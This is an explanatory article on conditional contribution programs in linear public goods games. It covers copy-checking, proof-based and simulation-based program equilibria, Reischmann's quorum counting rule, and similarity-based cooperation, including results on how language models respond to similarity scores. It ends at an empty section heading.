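# Threshold and minimum-matching programs in public goods games

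## What is a conditional program in a public goods game?

A public goods game is a model of a group whose members can each pay towards something that benefits all of them. Each member does best by letting the others pay, but if nobody pays, they all end up worse off than if everyone had paid. Economists use the model to study goods such as flood defences or clean air.

A conditional program is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes a player's contribution depend on what the others contribute. Examples are "contribute if at least three others contribute" and "contribute as much as the lowest contributor among the others." When the others have submitted rules like these, contributing less can lower a player's own payoff, because their programs may then contribute less too. Whether it does depends on the exact condition, and some conditions that look generous make it profitable to let others contribute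 instead.

### The linear public goods game

There are n players, each with one unit to spend. Player i chooses an amount xᵢ between 0 and 1 to contribute, and her payoff is

1 − xᵢ + m · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The first term, 1 − xᵢ, is what she keeps, and the rest is her benefit from the good. The marginal return m is what each player gains from one unit contributed by anyone, including herself. Experimenters often describe the same game as a pool. The players contribute to the pool, the experimenter multiplies it by a factor r, and each player receives an equal share, so the marginal return is r/n.

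The marginal return, m, lies between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes her unit gives up 1 and gets back m, so she loses 1 − m however much the others contribute. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is her best choice whatever the others choose. But her unit returns m to each of the n players, and the total, nm, is more than the 1 she gave up. The group's total payoff is therefore highest when everyone contributes everything. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out that the dilemma disappears outside these limits, because a contribution brings no benefit to society when r is below 1 and is always in the player's own interest when r is above n.

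This example has five players and a marginal return of 0.4, which is the same as doubling the pool and splitting it five ways. These values are common in experiments. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models cooperate, uses the same payoff formula and has this as one of its settings. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies social norms among simulated agents, uses 0.4 as its main value for the marginal return. For now, we assume that each player contributes her whole unit or nothing. A player who contributes nothing is a defector, and a defector who benefits from what others contribute is a free rider.

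| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each defector | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10.0 |

Within a row, a defector always has exactly 1 more than a contributor. But a contributor who defects gains only 0.6, whichever row she starts from, because her withdrawal also moves the whole group up one row. If all five contribute and one of them stops, her payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.6, while each of the other four drops from 2.0 to 1.6, a combined loss of 1.6.

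When nobody contributes, every player gets 1.0, as the top row shows. A lone contributor gets only 0.4, and two contributors get 0.8 each. Contributors do better than 1.0 only when there are at least three of them. The top row has defectors but no free riders, because nobody has contributed anything for them to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same distinction between a good that nobody produces and a good that some people produce while others merely enjoy it.

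The good in this game is non-rival: one person's use of it leaves no less for the others. It is also non-excludable, so nobody can keep a person who did not pay from using it. A street lamp, for example, lights the road for everyone who walks there, and the households that paid for it cannot switch it off for one that did not. In the formula, the benefit term is the same for every player, whatever she contributed. This limits what conditional behaviour can do because, as *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) notes, a group member cannot withhold cooperation from one individual without affecting everybody else.

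A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only her own choice. Since contributing nothing is dominant, the game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because full contribution would give all five players 2.0 instead of 1.0. Full contribution is Pareto efficient, but so are some outcomes with free riding. If four players contribute and one does not, the free rider gets 2.6, the most that anyone can get in this game, and any change would leave her with less.

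A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on her when she makes her best reply to whatever they do. Here the worst they can do is contribute nothing, and her best reply is to keep her own unit. She then gets 1, so the minimax payoff equals the baseline. She can guarantee herself this much without knowing anything about the others by never contributing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, analyse the same linear game but leave the initial unit out of the payoff, which makes their baseline 0 but doesn't change the incentives.

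### From actions to programs

The effect of submitting programs is easiest to see with two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs: both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Defecting is dominant, and yet mutual cooperation is better for both. (A public goods game with two players and all-or-nothing contributions is a prisoner's dilemma. With m = 0.6, for example, the four payoffs are 1.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.6.)

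In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses an action for her and can take the other players' programs into account before doing so. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by changing only her own. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers two programmers who must each decide whether to open a private resource, such as disk space, to public use. Each would like to use the other's space and keep her own closed.

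Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one of them submits a different program instead, her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1. So it is an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, and they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

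A program can compare another program's text with its own without circularity, as Howard showed with a 37-line program in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions and the next 18 repeat them as data, so the program can check both halves of the other text against the data it carries. Howard then imagined a tournament in which five copies of such a program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. The constant defectors score 1 point per game, for a total of 9 each. The copy-checkers also score 1 point against each defector, but they score 2 against each of the four other copies, for a total of 13 each.

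Howard learned just before publication that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. The economist Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in a book in 1998, and Tennenholtz later developed it into a general theory. Recent papers usually call the copy-checking program CliqueBot. Submitting programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

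Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Under this folk theorem, named after similar results on repeated games, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce those payoffs by some choice of strategies, randomised or not, and each player gets at least her minimax payoff. In the proof, all players submit the same longer copy-checking program, which contains a plan for everyone and a punishment for each possible deviator. If the text of one player's program differs, the other programs carry out the strategies that hold her to her minimax payoff.

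For the five players with a marginal return of 0.4, the folk theorem allows many equilibrium outcomes. All five can contribute and get 2.0 each, or none can contribute. Four can also contribute while the fifth rides free, because the contributors' 1.6 and the free rider's 2.6 both exceed the baseline. An outcome in which exactly two players always contribute cannot be an equilibrium, because those two would get 0.8 each and could do better by submitting a program that never contributes. The theorem does not predict which of the possible outcomes a group would reach.

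The copy-checking construction is also brittle. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces in one line are enough to stop two otherwise identical programs from recognizing each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same criticism in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, noting that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other. Gudmundsson and Hougaard add that a copy-checking program also defects against a program that always cooperates, since the texts don't match. In a larger group, one mismatch can make everyone defect. If four players submit the same copy-checking program, which requires five identical texts, and the fifth submits it with one extra space, all five defect and get the baseline, even though all five were willing to contribute.

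### Threshold and minimum-matching programs

A threshold program decides whether to contribute based on what the other players' programs do, not how they are written. It contributes if at least k of the other players contribute, where k is its threshold, and otherwise contributes nothing. For example, the program "contribute if at least three others contribute" has a threshold of k = 3. It contributes when three others do, whether those three submitted the same text, a translation of it into another programming language, or an unconditional promise to contribute.

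With n players, k ranges from 0 to n − 1. At k = 0 the program always contributes. At k = n − 1 it contributes only if everyone else does; this is the unanimity program, which has k = 4 in the group of five. David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, whereas among a thousand people each looks for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest. The unanimity program is meant to put every member of a larger group in the position of one of the two neighbours. Thresholds between the extremes tolerate some defectors, but not every such threshold sustains contributions.

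Counting the player herself is often convenient. The quorum q is the required number of contributors including her, so q = k + 1. The program with k = 3 has a quorum of four. Authors differ on whether to include the player in the count, and an error of one changes the results. For example, in a separate game about joining a project, Liu and colleagues use k for a number that includes the player, which is q here.

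"Threshold" also has another meaning in this literature. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), it means the minimum total contribution needed to produce the good at all, as with a bridge that is useless when half built. The linear game has no such minimum, because every unit contributed brings each player 0.4. Any threshold in it comes from the programs the players submit.

Threshold programs are less arbitrary than they may look, because two restrictions rule out every alternative except never contributing. In the group of five, with all-or-nothing contributions, the other four players can act in 16 different combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules that assign a response to each combination. If a rule may depend only on how many others contribute, and not on who they are, 32 rules are left. If it also never responds to more contributors by contributing less, six are left: never contribute,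 and the threshold programs with k from 0 to 4. Gudmundsson and Hougaard, who call such rules reaction functions, impose the same two restrictions on players in investment games and call them symmetry and monotonicity.

Counting contributors is too coarse when players can contribute part of their unit. A minimum-matching program instead contributes as much as the lowest contribution among the other players. If the other four contribute 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it contributes 0.5. If one of them contributes nothing, so does the program. When contributions are all or nothing, this is the same rule as the unanimity program, since the lowest of the others' contributions is 1 only if all of them contribute. With two players, both programs mean "cooperate if and only if the other does", and Gudmundsson and Hougaard find that among reaction functions this is the only way to support mutual cooperation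 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Both kinds of program have a condition about what the other players do, and neither needs the other programs' text to match its own. What the other players do may depend on conditions in their own programs. If all five players submit the unanimity program, every program's condition is consistent with all five contributing and also with nobody contributing.

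## What does a program check, and how are circular conditions resolved?

A condition such as "if at least three others contribute" doesn't specify how a program checks whether they do. The players submit their programs before anyone contributes, so no program can observe the contributions first. It has to decide from what it can inspect beforehand, or leave the comparison to a coordinator who collects all the programs.

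### Four kinds of condition

In a group of five with a marginal return of 0.4, three players submit identical copies of one program. The fourth submits a program with a threshold of k = 3, written in another programming language, and the fifth submits a program that always contributes. All five players are willing to contribute if the others do, but whether all of them contribute depends on what the three copies check.

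Suppose the copies check the source text of the other programs and require five identical texts. Two of the texts differ, so the copies defect. The fourth player's program needs three other contributors and there is only one, so it also defects. The unconditional contributor gets 0.4, and the other four get 1.4 each.

The copies can also use the source text to work out what the other programs will do, either by searching for a proof that another program contributes or by running it. The programming language then makes no difference, and all five can end up contributing, for 2.0 each. However, each of the four conditional programs has to reason about programs that are reasoning about it. It may also be impossible, as Cooper and colleagues note, to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, though one can still run it.

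A program that checks its opponent's behaviour can also check how that opponent would act against other programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs for the two-player game. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot because FairBot gives up a higher payoff when it cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway.

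A condition on actions cannot distinguish a conditional contributor from an unconditional one, since both take the same action. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's reaction functions are conditions on actions. They are much simpler than programs that inspect programs. In a game with two players and two actions, each player has only four reaction functions to choose from. The players give their functions to a coordinator, who looks for a set of contributions consistent with all of them. If the three copies in the example have a threshold of k = 3, there are two such sets, one in which all five players contribute and one in which only the unconditional contributor does.

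Finally, the copies could use a similarity score, a number that expresses how alike two players' decisions are, and contribute if the others are similar enough. They would not look at the others' programs or actions. The outcome depends on how the score is computed. Comparing texts would rate the fourth player's program as different from the copies, while comparing decisions would rate it as the same.

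### Several consistent outcomes, or none

A fixed point is an outcome in which every program's output agrees with its own condition, given what the other programs do. If all five players submit threshold programs with the same k between 1 and 4, full contribution and universal defection are both fixed points, as with the unanimity program.

The only two consistent outcomes are that everyone contributes or that no one does. In a mixed outcome, a defector counts one more contributor than a contributor does, because a contributor doesn't count herself. So if enough others contribute to satisfy the contributor's program, enough also contribute to satisfy the defector's, and it should have contributed too.

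Some combinations of rules have no fixed point. Suppose one player contributes exactly when her neighbour does, and the neighbour contributes exactly when the first player doesn't. Whatever they do, one of them breaks her own rule. Barasz and colleagues see this as the weakness of an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for fixed points directly. Many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the search does not determine what a program should do.

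Threshold programs always have a fixed point because they are monotone, meaning that a program never lowers its own player's contribution when the others contribute more. Together, the programs form a map that takes a list of contributions and returns the contributions the programs would make in response. If every program is monotone, raising a number in the input list never lowers a number in the output list. Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point, including a greatest one, in which every player contributes at least as much as in any other fixed point.

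With all-or-nothing contributions, the greatest fixed point is easy to find by hand:

1. Assume that everybody contributes.
2. Apply each program's condition, and remove the players whose condition fails.
3. Repeat with those who remain, until nobody else drops out.

Since the programs are monotone, nobody who has dropped out comes back, so the procedure stops after a few rounds. It also never removes a player who contributes in some other fixed point, because everyone she relies on is contributing at the start and, by the same reasoning, none of them drops out before she does. Starting with no contributors and adding players leads to the least fixed point instead.

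The result can depend on where the search starts. If all five players submit the unanimity program, the search from the top ends with 2.0 for each player, while the search from the bottom stops at once with 1.0 for each, because no program contributes first. But the greatest fixed point is not always best for everyone. If two players have a threshold of k = 1 and the other three never contribute, the greatest fixed point has two contributors, who get 0.8 each instead of the 1.0 they would get if nobody contributed. Gudmundsson and Hougaard address such conflicts by defining equilibrium to require a single fixed point that every player likes at least as much as any other fixed point.

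There is no circularity if the players are put in a fixed order and each program checks only earlier players. Player 2's program then checks only player 1, player 3's checks only players 1 and 2, and so on. This gives exactly one fixed point, which a coordinator can compute by running the programs in that order. But player 1's program depends on nobody, so it is no longer conditional.

### Reischmann's counting rule

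In *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, Reischmann (2015) turns the choice of the greatest fixed point into a counting rule. Each player sends a quorum, which is a whole number from 1 to n + 1. A player who sends 1 always contributes, and one who sends n + 1 never does, because there are only n players.

The number of contributors is the largest K for which at least K players have a quorum of K or less. Those players contribute, and the rest keep their units. If five players have quorums of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 6, the first four contribute. All four have a quorum of 4 or less, and a fifth contributor is ruled out because the last player requires six.

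| K | Players with a quorum of K or less | At least K? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | no |

The largest K that passes is 4, so the first four players contribute and get 1.6 each, while the fifth gets 2.6. The two players with a quorum of 3 need the two with a quorum of 4, who need them in turn, and the rule lets all four contribute together. The search from the top gives the same answer, since only the fifth player drops out.

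The rule never lets in more than K players. If more than K players had a quorum of K or less, at least K + 1 players would have a quorum of K + 1 or less. K + 1 would then pass the test too, so K would not be the largest number that passes.

For the group with the unconditional contributor, the quorums are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Both K = 1 and K = 5 pass, and the rule picks 5. Changing one player's quorum can change the result a great deal. In another of Reischmann's examples, the quorums are 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and everybody contributes. If one of the first three players raises her quorum to 6, only the two players with quorums of 1 contribute.

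Older mechanisms for public goods often set a minimum total in advance and produce nothing below it. Reischmann notes that the designer must choose that minimum without knowing how much the players value the good, and can easily get it wrong. Under the counting rule, the numbers the players send determine the cut-off.

To collect the numbers and carry out the result, Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running. The players submit their rules and deposits. The contract computes a fixed point, pays the contributions out of the deposits and returns the rest.

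### What happens without monotone conditions

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also consider players who may submit any reaction function, monotone or not. They prove that every outcome of the game is then an equilibrium outcome if there are at least four players, or three players with at least three actions each. This does not always hold for three players with two actions each. In the group of five, one of these equilibrium outcomes is that one player contributes alone and gets 0.4, although she would have had at least 1 if she had kept her unit.

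The proof assigns each player a part in the chosen outcome and places the players in a circle. Each player's rule is to play her part unless the player before her plays his and the player after her does not, in which case she does the opposite. When everybody plays the assigned part, all players follow their rules. In every other outcome, at least two players break theirs. A player who submits a different rule can remove only her own violation, so she cannot create a new fixed point.

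Suppose the chosen outcome is that player 1 contributes alone, and she submits a program that never contributes instead. The rules of the other four now work out like this:

- Player 2 defects.
- Player 3 contributes exactly if player 4 does.
- Player 5 contributes exactly if player 4 does not.
- Player 4 contributes exactly if player 3 defects and player 5 contributes.

No outcome satisfies all the rules. If player 4 contributes, so does player 3, and then player 4's rule requires player 4 to defect. If player 4 defects, player 3 defects and player 5 contributes, and then player 4's rule requires player 4 to contribute.

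The theorem therefore depends on player 1's payoff when there is no fixed point. Gudmundsson and Hougaard set this payoff to minus infinity, so she prefers 0.4. They describe it as a convention for ranking profiles that nobody can carry out, not as a punishment.

The result changes if the contract returns all deposits when the rules conflict, so that every player keeps her unit and gets 1. Player 1 can then secure at least 1 by never contributing, so her contributing alone is no longer an equilibrium outcome. The same reason rules out all 15 outcomes with one or two contributors. The other 17 of the 32 possible outcomes remain, because they give every player at least 1 and the circular rules still prevent a deviator from doing better. These are exactly the all-or-nothing outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

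So the additional outcomes come entirely from the value assigned to having no outcome. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction highly artificial. For public goods games, they restrict players to monotone rules, which guarantee that a fixed point exists, so the value assigned to having no outcome plays no role.

### Reaching the answer by proof

Programs that can read each other's code don't need a coordinator. Suppose each threshold program searches for a proof that at least k other players contribute, then contributes if it finds one and defects otherwise. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out the outcome in which every program fails to find a proof and defects.

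The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. For a statement E, let □E mean "there is a proof of E". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves "□E implies E", then it also proves E. The system can therefore prove "□E implies E" only for statements E that it can also prove. If it is consistent, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

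Barasz and colleagues, following Vladimir Slepnev, apply Löb's theorem to two FairBots with different source texts. Let A be the statement that one of them cooperates, and B the statement that the other does. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so □A implies B and □B implies A. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies A and B. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

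The argument also applies to threshold programs. Suppose a group has at least k + 1 players, each with a program whose threshold is k or lower, and let E be the statement that everyone in the group contributes.

1. Assume that there is a proof of E.
2. Each member of the group has at least k fellow members, so there is also a proof that at least k others contribute.
3. Each member's program finds such a proof and contributes, so E is true.
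4. These steps use only the texts of the programs, so the system can carry them out itself and prove that □E implies E.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves E, and everyone in the group contributes.

With quorums of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 6, the group consists of the first four players. Each needs two or three others and has three, so all four contribute. If the proof system proves only true statements, proof search cannot lead to more contributors than Reischmann's rule. A program contributes only after finding a proof that enough others do, so every contributor's quorum is met, and K is the largest number of contributors for which that is possible.

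Barasz and colleagues explain that the programs don't settle on mutual defection because contributing requires a proof and defecting is the default. Suppose instead that each program defects if it can prove that fewer than k others contribute, with k at least 1, and otherwise contributes. This rule could still be described as "contribute if at least k others do". But a proof that all five defect would now make all five defect, so by Löb's theorem they do. Two programmers who agree on the threshold can therefore write programs that behave very differently.

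This method is less brittle than comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different formal systems. The search can also be finite, since checking all proofs up to a sufficiently large length gives the same result. Proving that another program will defect is harder because it requires proving that the other program will find no proof, as noted in the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. This requires assuming that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. For the same reason, PrudentBot uses a stronger system to check how its opponent treats a defector.

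James Payor found a shorter proof of group cooperation. Let E be the statement that everybody contributes, and suppose each program contributes if it can prove "□E implies E", that is, that a proof of everyone's contribution would be enough to bring it about. Payor's lemma then yields E. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) sets out the proof. E trivially implies "□E implies E", so if E is provable, "□E implies E" is provable too, and the programs contribute. This argument itself proves that □E implies E, which is the condition each program checks, so they all contribute. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's condition is logically equivalent to the original FairBot's, so the program is not really new.

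Kumar tries to extend the lemma to programs that are confident in a statement but have no proof of it. In this version, three programs each require a different level of confidence, and they all cooperate once the evidence meets the highest of these levels. The extension is doubtful. Abram Demski objects that it treats every statement with probability 1 as provable, which is false in the logic Kumar uses, and Kumar later called the argument's framing somewhat confused.

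### Reaching the answer by simulation

A program that runs the other programs risks an endless loop, because they will run it in turn. For two players, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program should cooperate without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy its action. Each simulation then starts 1 − ε new ones on average, so the chain eventually ends. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the simulations can multiply without end. With five players, the average is 4 − 4ε, so the programs would have to contribute without simulating at least three quarters of the time to be sure of stopping. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and uses this count as its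 time step. At step 0 it acts without simulating. At any later step it runs all the programs on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, which places them at earlier steps. Every branch therefore reaches step 0, and the programs stop with probability 1.

A threshold program can use this method to search from the top. It contributes at step 0, and at every later step it applies its condition to what the programs did one step earlier. If all the programs do this and ε is small, they almost always reach the greatest fixed point before they act. If they defect at step 0 instead, they never start contributing, unless enough other players contribute unconditionally.

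Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They do obtain a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. The linear public goods game is one of these, because each unit contributed adds 0.4 to everyone's payoff whatever the others do.

### Similarity scores

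*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) studies players who know only how similar they are to one another. The score bᵢⱼ is the probability, from player i's point of view, that player j would change her choice in the same way if i changed hers. An outcome in which everyone does the same thing is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by changing her choice, given that others may change with her.

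In the public goods game, suppose everyone contributes and player i considers keeping her unit. She saves 1 and loses the return m on her own contribution. She also expects to lose m · bᵢⱼ for each other player j, who may stop contributing as well. Her expected gain is

1 − m · (1 + the sum of her scores with the others).

Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every player's scores with the others add up to at least 1/m − 1. With a marginal return of m = 0.4, the sum must be at least 1.5. If a player has equal scores with four others, each score must be at least 0.375. A player with scores of 0.75 with two of them and 0 with the other two also just meets the condition.

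The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that universal defection is an equilibrium when each player's scores add up to at most 1.5. So if all the scores are equal, the only equilibrium in which everybody acts alike is full contribution when the scores are above 0.375 and universal defection when they are below it. A choice between these fixed points arises only at exactly 0.375.

In the group with the unconditional contributor, the score could be the share of situations in which two programs make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues use a similar agreement rate for most of their scores. The four programs with a threshold of k = 3 then score 1 with each other. They contribute in 5 of the 16 situations, so they score 5/16, or about 0.31, with the program that always contributes. Each one's scores add up to 3.31, more than twice the required total. The 0.31 is misleading because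 the unconditional contributor's choice never changes, but the sum is still 3 without it.

Replacing a threshold program with one that defects can cause the other programs to contribute less, whereas a similarity score gives a player only evidence about what the others will do. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium requires some acceptance of evidential decision theory, in which a player treats her own choice as evidence about the choices of similar players. A player who considers only what her choice causes will still defect, however high the scores are.

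Kundu and colleagues also gave similarity scores to language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models moved from defecting to cooperating as the score rose, and cooperated fully from a score between 60% and 80%. The hardest of the five games was a public goods game with three players and a marginal return of 0.5. The calculated limit for this game is 50%, but of the five models tested on it, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

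The models were also poor at distinguishing informative scores from meaningless ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, when Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

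## Which thresholds make contributing an equilibrium?

If all five players submit a threshold program with the same k, all five contribute, whatever k is, as long as a coordinator carries out the greatest fixed point, as Reischmann's counting rule does. But full contribution is an equilibrium only if no player would do better with a different program, which requires k to be 4.

### When everyone submits the same threshold

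A player can switch to any program, but we only need to check two alternatives, always contributing and never contributing. Any program she submits ends up either contributing or not, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that one of these two would have done just as well for her. If everybody already contributes, switching to the program that always contributes changes nothing, so we only need to check the one that never contributes.

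Suppose one of the five players submits a program that never contributes. Each of the other four programs then counts three other contributors instead of four. If k is 3 or less, those four programs still contribute, and the defector's payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.6. If k is 4, they all stop contributing, and the defector's payoff falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

The same reasoning works for any number of players. After one player defects, each remaining contributor counts n − 2 other contributors. If k is at most n − 2, they keep contributing and the defector gains 1 − m, which is positive because m is below 1. If k = n − 1, they all stop, and the defector gets 1 instead of nm, which is a loss because m is above 1/n. So when everyone has the same threshold, only the unanimity program makes full contribution an equilibrium.

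With k = 3, the programs keep contributing if one member defects, whatever her reason, so each of the five can gain 0.6 by being the only defector. If two defect, the other three stop and everybody gets 1.0. A group that chooses k = 3 presumably wants to keep going if one member fails to pay. With the unanimity program, one faulty program stops all the others.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard reach the unanimity program in a different way. They look for monotone rules with two properties. First, when all the other players share a rule, a player using such a rule does at least as well as by adopting theirs. Second, the rule's response depends only on the total of the others' contributions. In a public goods game, the rules with both properties match the others' average contribution, rounded up or down. With all-or-nothing contributions, these are the threshold programs from k = 1 to k = 4. Always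 rounding down gives the unanimity program, because the average is below 1 unless everyone else contributes. Always rounding up gives k = 1, because a single contributor raises the average above 0. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend rounding down, because a player can profit by contributing less than a group that rounds up.

Unanimity has the same effect on contracts. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, players can sign a contract that makes defectors give up part of their own payoff. If the contract takes effect only when everybody signs, signing is a dominant strategy. In the group of five, any penalty above 0.6 would be enough to deter defection. A player who refuses to sign cancels the contract and gets 1.0. Signing gets her 2.0 if the others also sign and leaves her no worse off if they don't. If four signatures were enough to bind the four who signed, the fifth player could stay out and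 collect 2.6.

### When only some players contribute

Suppose three of the five players submit programs with k = 2 (a quorum of three), and the other two submit programs that never contribute. The three contributors get 1.2 each and the two free riders get 2.2 each. Reischmann uses this case to show that his mechanism has equilibria between zero and full contribution.

Nobody gains by switching. If one of the three contributors withdraws, the other two each count only one other contributor, so they stop too, and she gets 1.0 instead of 1.2. If a free rider contributes, nobody else changes what they do, so she pays 1, gets 0.4 back and ends up with 1.6 instead of 2.2.

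If all five players had submitted k = 2, any one of them could have defected without losing the others' contributions. With three such players, the same threshold is stable because the number of contributors exactly meets the quorum. Each contributor is pivotal, meaning that her withdrawal would make the others stop contributing. With four contributors and a quorum of three, the arrangement is no longer stable, because any one of the four could leave and the other three would still contribute.

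In general, q players with a quorum of q and n − q players who never contribute are in equilibrium if mq is at least 1. Each contributor gets mq and would get 1 if she withdrew. If the marginal return m is 0.4, q must be at least 2.5, so the smallest possible group of contributors has three members.

Contributing can be an equilibrium even if only some of the others stop when a pivotal contributor withdraws. If d others stop when she does, she saves 1 and loses m(1 + d), so she gains nothing by withdrawing when d is at least 1/m − 1. Here that minimum is 1.5, so two others stopping is enough. Programs with different thresholds can also meet this condition, as the quorums of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 do.

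Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined the minimum size of a viable coalition as the smallest number of people who can do better by contributing together than if nobody contributed, even when everyone else free rides. The coalition's members resent the free riders, who do better still. Schelling supposed that an enforceable contract, coercion or a golden rule would hold the coalition together. Threshold programs can also hold it together if their quorum equals this minimum size.

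Many treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* notes that such clauses are particularly frequent where countries have strong incentives to free-ride, and models how countries arrive at both the minimum and the number of signatories. Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, gives the example of the US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, whose member states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, similarly find that in equilibrium, players may set up an institution that punishes free riders but governs only some of the players.

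### Reischmann's theorem

Reischmann's Theorem 2.2 shows that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome of his mechanism if and only if no player strictly prefers the baseline to it.

To prove the "if" part, take an outcome that no player would give up for the baseline, and let K be the number of contributors. Let each contributor send a quorum of K and everyone else send n + 1, which means that they never contribute. The counting rule then produces the chosen outcome, and no player can do better by sending a different number:

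- If a contributor sends a lower number, nothing changes.
- If a contributor sends a higher number, only K − 1 players are still willing to contribute in a group of K. Nobody contributes, and she gets the baseline, which she does not prefer.
- If a defector sends K + 2 or more, nothing changes.
- If a defector sends K + 1 or less, she joins the contributors. The others act as before, so she loses 1 − m.

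For the "only if" part, suppose some player strictly prefers the baseline to the outcome. She can send n + 1 and keep her unit. She gets at least 1 whatever numbers the others have sent, which is more than the outcome gives her. So the outcome is not an equilibrium outcome.

A defector never prefers the baseline, so the condition only restricts contributors. If all players have the same marginal return m, it requires that mK is at least 1 or that nobody contributes. When mK is exactly 1, the condition holds because contributors gain nothing by withdrawing. For example, with a marginal return of 0.5, two contributors get exactly 1 each, the same as if they withdrew.

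The theorem concerns outcomes, and many sets of quorums can lead to an equilibrium outcome without being equilibria themselves. If all five players send a quorum of three, all of them contribute, but each would gain by defecting. Full contribution is still an equilibrium outcome because it also results when all five send a quorum of five, which is an equilibrium.

In the group of five, the equilibrium outcomes are the same 17 all-or-nothing outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

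| Contributors | Number of outcomes | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each defector | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

Under Reischmann's rule, the players can reach any of these outcomes by each sending a number from 1 to 6, without comparing source texts or writing punishments for particular players.

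Reischmann points out that all the equilibrium outcomes except zero contribution are Pareto efficient, even though their total payoffs differ. With three contributors, the group gets 8 instead of the 10 it would get if all five contributed. But if the two free riders joined in, each would contribute 1 and get back only 0.8 from their two units, so each one's payoff would fall from 2.2 to 2.0. Free riders would each gain from joining together only if there were at least three of them.

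### Who gets to ride free?

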